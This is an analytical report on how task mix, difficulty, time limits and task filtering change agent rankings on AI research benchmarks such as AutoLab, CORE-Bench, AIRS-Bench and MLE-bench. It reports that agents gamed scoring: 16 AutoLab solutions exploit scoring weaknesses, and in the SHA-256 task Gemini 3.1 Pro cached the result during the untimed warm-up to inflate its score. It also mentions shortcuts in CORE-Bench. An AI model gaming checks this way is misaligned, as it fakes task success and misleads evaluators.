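In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 AutoLab tasks. Each task gives the agent a program that works but performs poorly, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic check scores the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. All seven models used the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code.

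The tasks fall into four families: model development (such as predicting the next frame of a video), system optimization (making programs faster), puzzles (such as designing a compression method), and CUDA (writing fast code for Nvidia GPUs). The table shows average scores from all three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published family averages.

| Model | All 36 | Model development (7) | System optimization (15) | Puzzles (10) | CUDA (4) | Equal weight for each family | Without puzzles |
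|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.785 | 0.675 | 0.852 | 0.617 | 0.732 | 0.696 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.476 | 0.655 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.879 | 0.493 | 0.645 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.590 | 0.816 | 0.490 | 0.635 | 0.589 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.793 | 0.386 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 0.785 | 0.301 | 0.546 | 0.491 |
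| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.214 | 0.472 | 0.415 |

Claude leads in three task families and GLM leads on puzzles. Giving each family equal weight doesn't change the order of the seven models. Removing the puzzles moves Gemini ahead of GPT-5.5 but doesn't otherwise change the order. Claude's first place is much more secure than its predecessor's was on MLS-Bench. If curators added puzzles like the existing ten and left the other 26 tasks unchanged, they would need about 82 puzzles before GLM overtook Claude.

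The order within each family is also close to the overall order, with a Kendall's tau between 0.71 and 0.90. This is most likely because the models differ more in ability here, with a gap of 0.237 between first and last. The middle positions are less certain. Gemini is fourth overall but second on model development, only 0.004 ahead of GLM.

Only 7 of the 36 tasks are in model development, the family closest to AI research. Many of the system optimization tasks are general programming problems, such as sorting numbers or joining two database tables faster. The model development column is therefore a better guide than the overall score to which model is best at AI research, although seven tasks give a less certain answer.

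A family's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary between models. The ten puzzles contribute 0.034 to Claude's lead of 0.237 over DeepSeek, while the four CUDA tasks contribute 0.045, because most models do well on puzzles and few do well on CUDA. Li and colleagues also found that the leader on CUDA depends on how they count the runs. Claude has the highest average, but GPT-5.5 leads 0.722 to 0.702 when only each model's best run on each task counts.

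The four task families make different demands on a model. Li and colleagues scored models separately on finding a good direction, producing code that works, and keeping or recovering progress after a setback. Averaged over the models, the scores for model development are the highest of the four families for working code (0.985) and the lowest for keeping progress (0.743). The CUDA scores are high for keeping progress (0.924) but the lowest of the four for finding a good direction (0.370). A model that often loses its best result will therefore be at a greater disadvantage in a suite with many model development tasks.

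A comparison can also favour agents whose developers tuned them on tasks from the same field. Li and colleagues had another model improve the scaffold for LongCat over four rounds, using three system optimization tasks. The new scaffold raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system optimization tasks, but gave no clear gain on the other task families. Such an agent would rise in a ranking dominated by system optimization without clearly improving at other kinds of task.

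### Tuning known methods or inventing new ones

Two suites can cover the same field and still test different kinds of work. One may test tuning, which means adjusting settings, applying known techniques and polishing an existing program, while the other tests inventing, which means proposing a new method and showing that it works. The MLS-Bench prompt normally tells agents to invent, and Lyu and colleagues compared it with a prompt that told them to optimize.

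Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models, scored about the same with both prompts. The other three scored higher when they could tune, especially after several attempts. In the main results, which use the invention prompt, those three average between 23.2 and 27.8, compared with 34.9 and 36.0 for the top two. A suite that rewards tuning would probably make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller.

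The agents' submissions fit this finding. Lyu and colleagues measured how closely each submission's code resembled the human methods the agent had seen, and submissions that resembled stronger methods scored higher. The relationship was statistically significant for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen individually, but not for Claude or Gemini. The weaker models' scores may therefore depend more on which methods they copied.

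AutoLab's automatic checks measure only performance, so tuning earns as much credit as invention. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three for each model on each task. A language model sorted them into eight categories, and the researchers checked by hand every solution it labelled novel.

| Kind of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combines several established optimizations | 111 | 44.0% |
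| Exploits a weakness in the scoring | 16 | 6.3% |
| Novel approach | 3 | 1.2% |

The three novel solutions came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat, which rank second, fifth and sixth on average score, while Claude, which ranks first, had none. Three solutions are far too few to rank models by originality, and the manual check could remove false claims of novelty but not find novel solutions that the language model had missed. Still, the results show that a ranking on AutoLab is almost no help in judging which model invents the most.

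A suite can also include or leave out experiment planning. For five language model pretraining tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced the first two of three full training runs with a compute budget of the same size. Agents could choose how large a model to train, from 51 to 345 million parameters, and for how long. Most did worse, and GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five models that improved. It used little of its budget, while Claude used a lot of compute and still did worse. Five tasks are not enough to show that GPT-5.4 plans better in general, but the result suggests that a suite with fixed experiments may favour different models from one where agents must plan their own.

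### Moving CORE-Bench to new fields

Changing the field while keeping the kind of work the same tests more directly how much the field matters. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with CORE-Bench, in which agents receive a paper's code and data, run the code and answer questions about the results. This is only one part of research, and most of the benchmark's papers are not about AI.

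The updated suite, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 13 tasks from computer science, 16 from medical science and 10 from the social sciences. The new suite, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), has 10 tasks from engineering, 5 from physics, 2 from economics and 2 from computer science. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, on both suites, varying the model, reasoning effort and number of helper agents.

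| Version of Codex CLI | CORE-Bench v1.1 (39 tasks) | New fields (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 97.4% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Scores stayed high in the new fields, averaging only about 3 points lower. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that near-perfect accuracy carries over to other disciplines. The ranking of the agents did not carry over. Of the 41 pairs of agents whose scores differ on both suites, 22 rank in the same order on both and 19 in the opposite order, which is close to chance.

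This doesn't show that agents specialize by field. One task is worth 5.3 points in the new suite, and even the 95% interval for a perfect score there extends down to 83.2%. Neither suite can separate agents that pass nearly everything, so their order changes between fields without showing a real difference in ability. All 12 agents also used the same scaffold, so the test in new fields can't show whether differences between scaffolds would persist. Those are the largest differences on CORE-Bench v1.1, where GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with Codex CLI but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold.

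The choice of papers can matter even when two agents have the same score. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, another open-source scaffold, but each scaffold passed six tasks that the other failed. Across all models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing the wrong quantity. OpenCode's 20 failures included eight where the agent ran out of time repeatedly attempting a fix and six where required software would not install. A suite with more papers that need old or conflicting software would probably favour CORE-Agent.

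### Removing flawed tasks

Curators also change a suite when they remove tasks found to be faulty. The hardest level of CORE-Bench originally had 45 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search records of what agents had done, then checked the suspicious cases by hand. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers in the key or questions that no agent could answer, and 20 with shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from an existing file without running the code. They repaired some tasks, removed others and added 10 new ones. The new list has 39 tasks, 29 of them from the original 45.

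Correcting errors in tasks tends to raise scores, while closing shortcuts tends to lower them. Either change can alter a ranking if the faults helped or hurt some agents more often than others. In a hypothetical suite of 24 tasks, five of which have shortcuts, agent A passes 20, including all five, and agent B passes 18, including one of the five. A leads by 83% to 75%, but without those five tasks, B leads by 89% to 79%.

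How curators look for faults can also bias the result. Nadgir and colleagues began with 30 candidate tasks for the new fields and kept 24 after a first round of checks, which covered both passes and failures. In a second round, they examined tasks that Codex CLI agents had failed, removing five and regrading one. If an agent had failed all five and passed 17 of the other 19, its score would rise from 71% to 89%. The removals may all be justified, but checking only failures misses faults that helped these agents pass. Part of the high accuracy in the new fields may come from this step.

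One AutoLab task shows how much a single fault can affect a published result. Li and colleagues tested whether models improve after writing down lessons from an earlier task. One of the 19 test tasks was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a short fingerprint of a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro computed the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up, stored it and returned it when timing began. This raised its best score on the task by 0.620 without making the calculation faster.

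Across all 19 tasks, Gemini's best scores rose by an average of only 0.003, which looks like no effect. Without the SHA-256 task, they would have fallen by an average of 0.031, so the lessons would appear to have made Gemini's best results worse. A curator could remove the task for every model, or keep it and repair the timing check. Removing it is easier, but it also discards the results of any model that legitimately sped up the calculation.

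## How do difficulty and time limits shift the comparison?

Task difficulty and time limits can favour some agents even when a suite has no faulty tasks and a fair mix of fields. Very hard tasks can hide real differences between agents, and a short time limit favours those that start fast.

### Tasks that every agent passes or fails

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that every agent gets the lowest score, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that every agent gets the highest. Because the agents tie in both cases, including the task in a plain average doesn't change their ranking, but it shifts every agent's average and narrows the gaps between them.

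Suppose agent A passes seven of ten tasks and agent B passes five. The table shows what happens when a curator adds ten tasks on which they always tie.

| Suite | Agent A | Agent B | Gap | A's passes divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten tasks | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Plus ten tasks that both fail | 35% | 25% | 10 points | 1.40 |
| Plus ten tasks that both pass | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 1.13 |

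A leads in every row, and the evidence that A is better hardly changes. But A's lead shrinks from 40% more tasks passed to 13% more once the suite includes easy tasks.

Agents score close to a ceiling on one of the 18 machine learning research tasks in FML-bench, which uses Fairlearn, a software library for making models fairer. Two of the six agents that Zou and colleagues tested scored 0.173 in all three rounds, which may be about the most the task allows, and the other four averaged between 0.152 and 0.170. The task adds 0.008 to 0.010 to each agent's 18-task average, but it changes the gap between any two agents by at most 0.001.

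### AIRS-Bench by difficulty

Lupidi and colleagues ranked the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks by their average score across all agents and runs, then split the ranking into four groups of five. The table shows each scaffold's average score in each group under the log rule. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

| Group | Greedy | ReAct | One-Shot | Greedy's lead over One-Shot | Share of the total lead |
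|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Expert | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |

Greedy, which searches a tree of candidate programs, beats One-Shot, which makes a single attempt, by 0.56 on the five easiest tasks and by 0.02 on the five hardest. The evidence that search helps a lot therefore comes from the easier tasks. On the ten easiest tasks, Greedy leads One-Shot by an average of 0.40. If the suite had only its ten hardest tasks, that lead would be 0.08, and Greedy's lead over ReAct would disappear.

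Search might still help by a large factor on the expert tasks, where Greedy's average score was three times One-Shot's. But both averages are close to zero and were published to only two decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7.

The ten easiest tasks account for 81% of Greedy's lead over One-Shot under the linear rule and 83% under the log rule. Greedy's lead over ReAct depends more on the scoring rule. On the five easiest tasks, it is 0.26 under the log rule but 0.01 under the linear rule. Under the linear rule, the easiest five are the molecule tasks, and both scaffolds score about 0.8 on them. A linear scale can leave little room between two good results, creating something like a ceiling that the log scale avoids.

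The difficulty groups are also based on the same scores they are supposed to explain. Six of the 14 agents use Greedy, so a task on which Greedy does very well gets a high average and lands in an easier group. Suppose One-Shot agents average 0.1 and ReAct agents 0.3 on each of two tasks, while Greedy agents average 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The overall averages are then 0.39 and 0.21. The first task would be among the easiest in AIRS-Bench and the second would fall in the hard group, only because search helped on the first. Part of the pattern in the table therefore comes from how the tasks were grouped. An evaluator could avoid this by measuring difficulty without using the agents being compared, for example by how long a task takes a person.

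Much of Greedy's lead comes from making valid submissions more often. Its six agents did so in 75% of their runs on average, compared with 25% for the six One-Shot agents, and every failed run scores 0. Greedy averages 0.33 over all runs and One-Shot averages 0.09. Dividing each average by the scaffold's share of valid runs gives about 0.44 per valid run for Greedy and 0.35 for One-Shot, a much smaller gap. This calculation probably overstates One-Shot's relative performance, because its valid runs are likely to come mostly from easier tasks and stronger models. It still suggests that Greedy's lead comes more from fixing broken programs than from improving working ones.

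The best run can beat the human result even on a task that is hard for the average agent. Runs beat the human result on four tasks, two in the easy group and two in the hard group (ride-share forecasting and the WinoGrande pronoun test). The published forecasting result came from a general-purpose model not trained on that data set, and an agent beat it by training a fairly simple network on the data.

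### The unsolved third of FrontierCS 2

FrontierCS 2, published in October 2026, has a larger floor of tasks that no agent passed, with 16 of its 48 tasks failed by all 12 agents that Mang and colleagues tested. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half.

| | All 48 tasks | Without the 16 unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 88% |
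| Any other agent | at most 48% | at most 72% |
| Claude's lead | at least 10 points | at least 16 points |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published counts. It makes the suite look nearly solved, while the middle column shows an agent that fails two tasks in five. Neither column is a better measure of ability in general. Dropping the unsolved tasks leaves only those that at least one of these agents passed, which inflates the whole group's scores. Keeping them leaves room to measure future agents but gives evaluators little information about current ones.

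Part of the floor comes from the pass rule, which requires a run to beat the paper's original code on every metric and every held-out test case. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of beating the original on each metric, it would pass 80% of tasks with one metric, 51% of tasks with three and 33% of tasks with five. Real metrics are correlated, since a good solution tends to do well on several, but a task with more metrics is still harder to pass.

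In one of the unsolved tasks, the agent has to speed up a video-generation model without lowering image quality. Most runs were faster than the original on every clip, but none kept every measure of image quality within the limits. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It was faster on every clip, and its videos were on average closer than the original's to the output of the slow, exact method. But it missed the quality limits on two clips, so its run counts the same in the pass rate as one that submitted nothing.

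Pass/fail grading can also obscure differences between agents. In a task about private database lookups, where a client reads an entry without the server learning which one, most agents passed by sending fewer bytes than the original. Muse Wonder 1.0 found a construction that saved far more bytes than any other passing run. Its pass counted the same as the others, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher on the task's 0–100 scale despite saving much less. Mang and colleagues noticed the construction only by reading the submissions.

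### One scale for agents and tasks

Mang and colleagues get more out of failed runs by fitting a statistical model that places agents and tasks on the same scale. They take the approach, called item response theory, from a capability index by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each agent has a strength and each metric has a difficulty. Metrics of a task that every run beats or misses together count as one, which leaves 115 across the 48 tasks. With *a* for the agent's strength, *b* for the metric's difficulty and *u* for how far this particular run landed above or below the agent's usual level, all in points, the chance of beating the metric is

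- 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *u* − *b*) / 10))

If *u* is 0, an agent has a 50% chance of beating a metric at its own level, 73% for one that is ten points easier and 27% for one that is ten points harder. An agent passes a task only if it beats every metric in the same run, so its chance of passing is the product of its chances on each metric, averaged over the possible values of *u*. A task's difficulty is the strength at which an agent would pass it half the time. Ignoring *u*, a task with one metric at 30 and another at 40 has a difficulty of about 45, higher than either metric alone.

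Mang and colleagues set the zero point using a weaker model, Kimi K2.7, which they ran only for this purpose. The fit also uses how far each run's final score was above or below the original's, so a near miss counts for more than a run that produced nothing.

In a simpler model without margins or prior assumptions, a task that every agent failed would have an infinite estimated difficulty and no effect on the agents' estimated strengths. Mang and colleagues keep the difficulty finite by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely. Their estimate for an unsolved task therefore depends partly on that assumption. They do not rank individual tasks by difficulty because the estimates are too uncertain.

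The median task's difficulty roughly matches the strongest agent's ability, and difficulty varies more across tasks than ability does across agents, so some tasks are too hard or too easy to separate most of the agents. The fitted scale ranks the agents in almost the same order as the pass rate does, so its main benefit is to show how uncertain the ranking is. The standard deviation of *u* is about 20 points, enough to move a 50% chance on a metric to 88% or 12%. With only one run of each agent on each task, the model can't separate luck from an agent's aptitude for that kind of task.

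### Two hours or thirty-two

RE-Bench is the best-known example of a time limit reversing a comparison. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts at the benchmark's seven tasks and compared them with attempts by AI agents. In 2024, the best agents scored higher than the experts when both had 2 hours, but lower when both had 32 hours.

A longer time limit can reverse which of the two scores higher when agents make fast early progress and then stall, while people start slowly and keep improving. In an invented example, an agent scores 0.40 after 2 hours and 0.50 after 32 hours, while a person scores 0.10 after 2 hours and 1.00 after 32.

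| Time budget | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 8 hours | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 16 hours | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 32 hours | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures assume that each doubling of the time adds the same amount. The person overtakes the agent after about 5.7 hours, so a curator who used only a 4-hour limit would conclude that agents are better, while one who used only an 8-hour limit would conclude that people are.

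RE-Bench's result applies to agents from 2024. People may take much longer to overtake newer agents, and on some tasks they may never do so. The result also covers a narrow range of work, mostly language modeling. Comparing people and agents over longer periods requires longer tasks, but METR's separate measurements of how long a task agents can complete include only a few very long ones.

More time helps only if an agent uses it well. In the six-day experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the instructions encouraged both agents to use their remaining budgets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours to spare, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success. A much shorter limit might have produced similar papers. The experiment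 covers only two cases and one repeat using another model and scaffold, so it shows that long budgets can go unused but does not measure how they affect results.

Agents in the same comparison can also work under different time limits. AIRS-Bench runs last 24 hours, though a Greedy agent's run can take about 36 when the time for evaluating solutions is included. A program written by a Greedy agent may run for up to four hours, but a ReAct agent's program must finish within one. ReAct agents therefore can't train a model that needs two hours in one go, whatever their research ability. Lupidi and colleagues kept the limits the same across tasks so that agents had equal resources, but they suspect that some tasks would have benefited from more time or computing power.

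### Steps, dollars and attempts

A limit on the number of experiments favours different agents than a limit on hours does. FML-bench allows each agent 100 steps, where a step is one run of the task's validation command, but doesn't limit how long the agent thinks between steps. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed step limit may affect how the agents rank.

The two leaders, The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch, finish almost level after 100 steps, but Autoresearch improves earlier. It first beats the baseline after about 9 steps, compared with 16 for The AI Scientist v2, and makes 19% of its final improvement in the second half of the run, compared with 30%. Both improve by about 0.19 on average. If those shares applied to the averages, Autoresearch would have been ahead at step 50, with an improvement of roughly 0.156 against 0.135. This estimate is rough because the shares come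 from validation data and are averages over many runs. The AI Scientist v2 also takes longer per run, 32.5 hours against 29.4, so a limit in hours would disadvantage it more than a limit in steps.

The value of a strategy also depends on how easy improvements are to find. Zou and colleagues divided the 18 tasks by how often small changes to the code helped. Autoresearch, which keeps only changes that help, ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth where they rarely did. Someone choosing tasks could therefore put it first or near the bottom by using only one kind. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. They also built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls. It ranked first or second on both kinds of task.

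FrontierCS 2 allows five hours on every task, but the number of times an agent may score its work on the development tests varies from 3 to 100. Eight of the nine machine learning tasks allow eight or fewer, while most database and programming-language tasks allow 100. Agents that improve by trial and error therefore have fewer chances to do so on the tasks closest to AI research.

Mang and colleagues also asked which agent would lead under a cost limit. At each budget, they kept the results of runs that finished within it and counted the others as submitting nothing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead depends on how Mang and colleagues price its tokens, because its recorded costs are lower bounds. Results could also differ under a real limit, because an agent that knew it had only a few dollars might submit an early version.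 Here, it gets no credit for a good solution that it was still improving.

Giving models more attempts can also change which one leads, as the results of *FrontierCS* (2025) show. This predecessor of FrontierCS 2 tests models on research problems from several areas of computer science and does not focus on AI research.

| Model | One attempt | Average of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.40 | 32.31 | 44.47 |
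| GPT 5.1 Thinking | 28.39 | 29.32 | 47.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 26.95 | 29.18 | 47.20 |
| GPT 5 Thinking | 23.74 | 27.12 | 44.78 |

Claude leads on one attempt and on the average of five, but comes fourth on the best of five. GPT 5.1's best attempt is about 18 points above its average, compared with 12 points for Claude, so its scores probably vary more. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of five would be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a model with a slightly lower mean and a larger spread could have the higher best score. The average of five is the better guide for someone who will use a single answer, and the best of five is better for someone who can easily test every answer and keep the best one.

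### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Curators who want a hard suite may test tasks on current models and keep the ones those models fail. This biases the ranking against the models used for filtering. Suppose a pool has 100 tasks, and models A and B each pass 50, including 30 that both pass. A's successor passes everything A passes and 25 more.

| Model | All 100 tasks | The 50 tasks that A failed |
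|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 40% |
| A's successor | 75% | 50% |

A and B are equally good on the pool, but B looks far better on the filtered suite. A's successor scores 25 points higher than A on the pool and 50 points higher on the filtered suite, so progress looks twice as fast there.

Some of that progress can appear without a new model. If results vary between runs, A will pass some of the filtered tasks on a second try. Suppose that A has a 90% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, a 50% chance on each of 20 and a 10% chance on each of the other 40. After one run, the curator would keep the tasks A failed, which would be about 4 from the first group, 10 from the second and 36 from the third. On a second run, A would pass about 12 of those 50, so its score on them would rise from 0% to 24% with no change to the model.

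A mild version of this has happened in AI research suites. When building MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues excluded competitions that newer models had largely solved, which removed successes from those models' records. Measuring the effect on the ranking would require the agents' scores on the excluded competitions. For AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues favoured problems where there was still room for better results. That criterion depends more on the problem than on any particular agent, so it should cause less bias, but it also helps explain why AIRS-Bench looks far from solved.

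Curators can reduce the bias by filtering with models that the suite will not rank, or by also publishing every model's score on the unfiltered pool. Filtering for middling difficulty avoids most floor and ceiling effects, but which tasks count as middling still depends on the agents the curators used. If the filtering models must be ranked, the evaluator should at least rerun them on the chosen tasks and exclude the filtering runs from their scores.

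## Does MLE-bench Lite give the same answer as MLE-bench?

The MLE-bench leaderboard gives each agent two scores, one on all 75 Kaggle competitions and one on the 22 easier ones that make up MLE-bench Lite. Across the whole leaderboard, agents rank in nearly the same order on both, but the strongest agents often rank differently on the two. Every agent scores higher on Lite.

### Three levels of complexity

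In each competition, the agent gets the original description and data and submits a file of predictions. It wins a medal if its result would have placed it in the top 10% to 40% of human teams, with the cutoff depending on how many teams entered. The headline score is the share of competitions in which the agent wins a medal.

Chan and colleagues estimated how long an experienced machine learning engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each competition, excluding the time to train models. The estimates are for an engineer working today, not for the original contestants.

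| Complexity | Estimated time | Competitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | Telling dogs from cats in photographs |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | Grading student essays |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | Finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls |

MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity tasks in MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues recommend it to anyone who lacks the resources to run the whole suite. It has 158 GB of data against 3.3 TB, and one pass takes at most 528 GPU-hours instead of 1,800. Lupidi and colleagues chose the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench to reproduce scores on a longer list of tasks, but the Lite tasks were not chosen to reproduce scores on the full MLE-bench.

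MLE-bench Lite also covers fewer kinds of problem. Eight of the 22 competitions are image classification, four are text classification and four use tables of data. None involves object detection, image segmentation or forecasting. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original paper, won no medals in those three categories.

The complexity labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a sensible solution does not necessarily win a medal. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of the low-complexity competitions, 8.8% of the medium ones and 10.0% of the high ones. For that agent, the low-complexity competitions were clearly easier than the rest, but the medium ones were no easier than the high ones.

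### How much Lite counts towards the full score

The full score weights each group by its number of competitions. With *L*, *M* and *H* for an agent's medal rates on the low, medium and high groups, it is

- (22 × *L* + 38 × *M* + 15 × *H*) / 75 = 0.293 × *L* + 0.507 × *M* + 0.200 × *H*

An agent that won a medal in every Lite competition and in no others would score 100% on Lite and 29.3% on the full suite. In a less extreme invented example, agent A wins medals in 90% of the low group, 10% of the medium group and none of the high group. Agent B wins medals in 60%, 50% and 40% of the same groups. A leads by 30 points on Lite, but B leads on the full suite by 50.9% to 31.5%.

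The other 53 competitions together count 2.4 times as much as the Lite ones in the full MLE-bench score. An agent that leads by 10 points on Lite therefore falls behind on the full benchmark if it trails by more than 4.2 points on those 53.

Three real entries on the leaderboard have the same Lite score and very different full scores.

| Agent | Lite (low) | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
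| Leeroo, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |

These agents look equally good in the Lite column alone. R&D-Agent's full score is only about half its Lite score, partly because it often failed to submit anything usable on harder competitions. *MARS* (2026), a paper on another research agent, compares R&D-Agent with ML-Master 2.0, which uses a DeepSeek model. On Lite, R&D-Agent made a valid submission in 77.3% of its runs and trailed ML-Master by 7.6 points. On the medium group, it made a valid submission in only 47.4% of runs, against 93.9% for ML-Master, and trailed by 29.8 points.

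If R&D-Agent had submitted as often as ML-Master on the medium group, while still winning medals with the same share of its submissions, it would have scored about 42% there instead of 21%. That estimate is probably too high, since the competitions where it failed to submit were likely the harder ones. It also ran for 12 hours per competition and ML-Master for 24, which could matter more on large data sets. Lite's small data sets make such weaknesses easy to miss.

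### The two columns of the leaderboard

In spring 2026, the official leaderboard had 28 entries with scores on both MLE-bench and MLE-bench Lite. Its maintainers had moved two others, Disarray and LoongFlow, to a separate list for using feedback from the test set. The entries differ in hardware and in running time, from 12 to 36 hours, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which agent is better designed. These differences matter less for comparing the Lite and full scores, since each pair comes from the same agent.

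The 28 entries form 378 pairs, ten of which tie on Lite. Lite and the full benchmark rank 350 of the other 368 pairs in the same order and 18 in the opposite order. Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores with the usual correction for ties, is 0.89, and Spearman's rho is 0.97.

This correlation overstates how well Lite predicts results on harder work, because the full score includes the 22 Lite competitions. Comparing Lite with only the other 53 competitions lowers tau to 0.85. The wide range of agents on the leaderboard, whose full scores run from 1.6% to 64.4%, also raises both figures, because almost any reasonable set of competitions would rank a 2026 agent above one from 2024.

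The next table lists all 18 pairs of agents that rank in a different order on Lite than on the full benchmark. Each agent in the first column has a higher full score but a lower Lite score than the agents in the last column of the same row. Brackets give an agent's Lite and full scores the first time it appears in the last column.

| Ahead on all 75 | Lite | All 75 | Agents that beat it on Lite |
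|---|---|---|---|
| AIBuildAI | 77.3 | 63.1 | MARS+ (78.8, 62.7), MLEvolve (80.3, 61.3), PiEvolve with 24 hours (80.3, 61.3) |
| MARS+ | 78.8 | 62.7 | MLEvolve, PiEvolve with 24 hours |
| Thesis | 65.2 | 48.4 | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 (68.2, 44.0), MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 (66.7, 38.7), R&D-Agent with GPT-5 (68.2, 35.1) |
| Famou-Agent | 62.1 | 43.6 | Operand ensemble (63.6, 39.6), MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 |
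| Operand ensemble | 63.6 | 39.6 | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | 66.7 | 38.7 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 |
| InternAgent | 62.1 | 36.4 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 |
| Neo | 48.5 | 34.2 | AIRA-dojo (55.0, 31.6), R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 (51.5, 30.2) |
| AIDE with GPT-4o | 18.6 | 8.6 | AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.7, 7.6) |

The top five agents by score on the full MLE-bench are Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro, AIBuildAI, MARS+, MLEvolve and PiEvolve. Of the ten pairs they form, three are tied on Lite, two are in the same order as on the full suite and five are in the reverse order. A team choosing between these five agents would learn almost nothing from Lite about their order on the full suite.

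The full suite does not separate the leaders well either. Their scores on it span 3.1 points, or 7 medals out of 225 (75 competitions with three runs each), and the published standard errors are 0.4 to 1.3 points. The leaders' changes in rank between Lite and the full suite mostly reflect uncertainty in both rankings.

The swaps involving R&D-Agent are stronger evidence. Thesis trails it by 3 points on Lite, which is within the error bars, but clearly leads it by 13.3 points on the full suite.

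The oldest case of two models switching places between Lite and the full benchmark is in the original MLE-bench paper, whose figures differ slightly from the leaderboard's. On Lite, AIDE scored 19.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with GPT-4o. On all 75 competitions, it scored 7.5% with Claude and 8.6% with GPT-4o. The standard error on Claude's Lite score was 4.9 points, so neither set of scores is enough to tell which model was better.

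### Less room at the top

Lite gives less information about agents as they improve. The nine entries with the highest Lite scores range from 74.2% to 80.3%, a difference of 4 medals in 66 runs. The same nine score from 52.0% to 64.4% on the full suite, a difference of 28 medals in 225 runs.

Progress looks slower on Lite for the same reason. Between the end of September 2025 and late February 2026, the best Lite score on the leaderboard rose 12 points, from 68.2% to 80.3%, while the best score on the full suite rose 28 points, from 36.4% to 64.4%.

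Weak agents show the reverse pattern because they win almost all their medals on Lite competitions. These competitions account for about 90% of the full MLE-bench score for AIDE with Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 37% for Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. The harder competitions therefore add little information about weak agents but provide most of the information about strong ones.

Lite can also be too hard to distinguish weak systems clearly. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) tests small open models on Lite's 22 competitions without a GPU. Five small models won medals in two or three competitions each, and a system combining all five won medals in four. The difference was clearer in comparisons with the median human, whom the combined system beat in nine competitions and the individual models beat in two to five. The paper includes the official Lite scores for context but warns that they are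 not comparable, since those agents used frontier models and ran for 12 to 24 hours.

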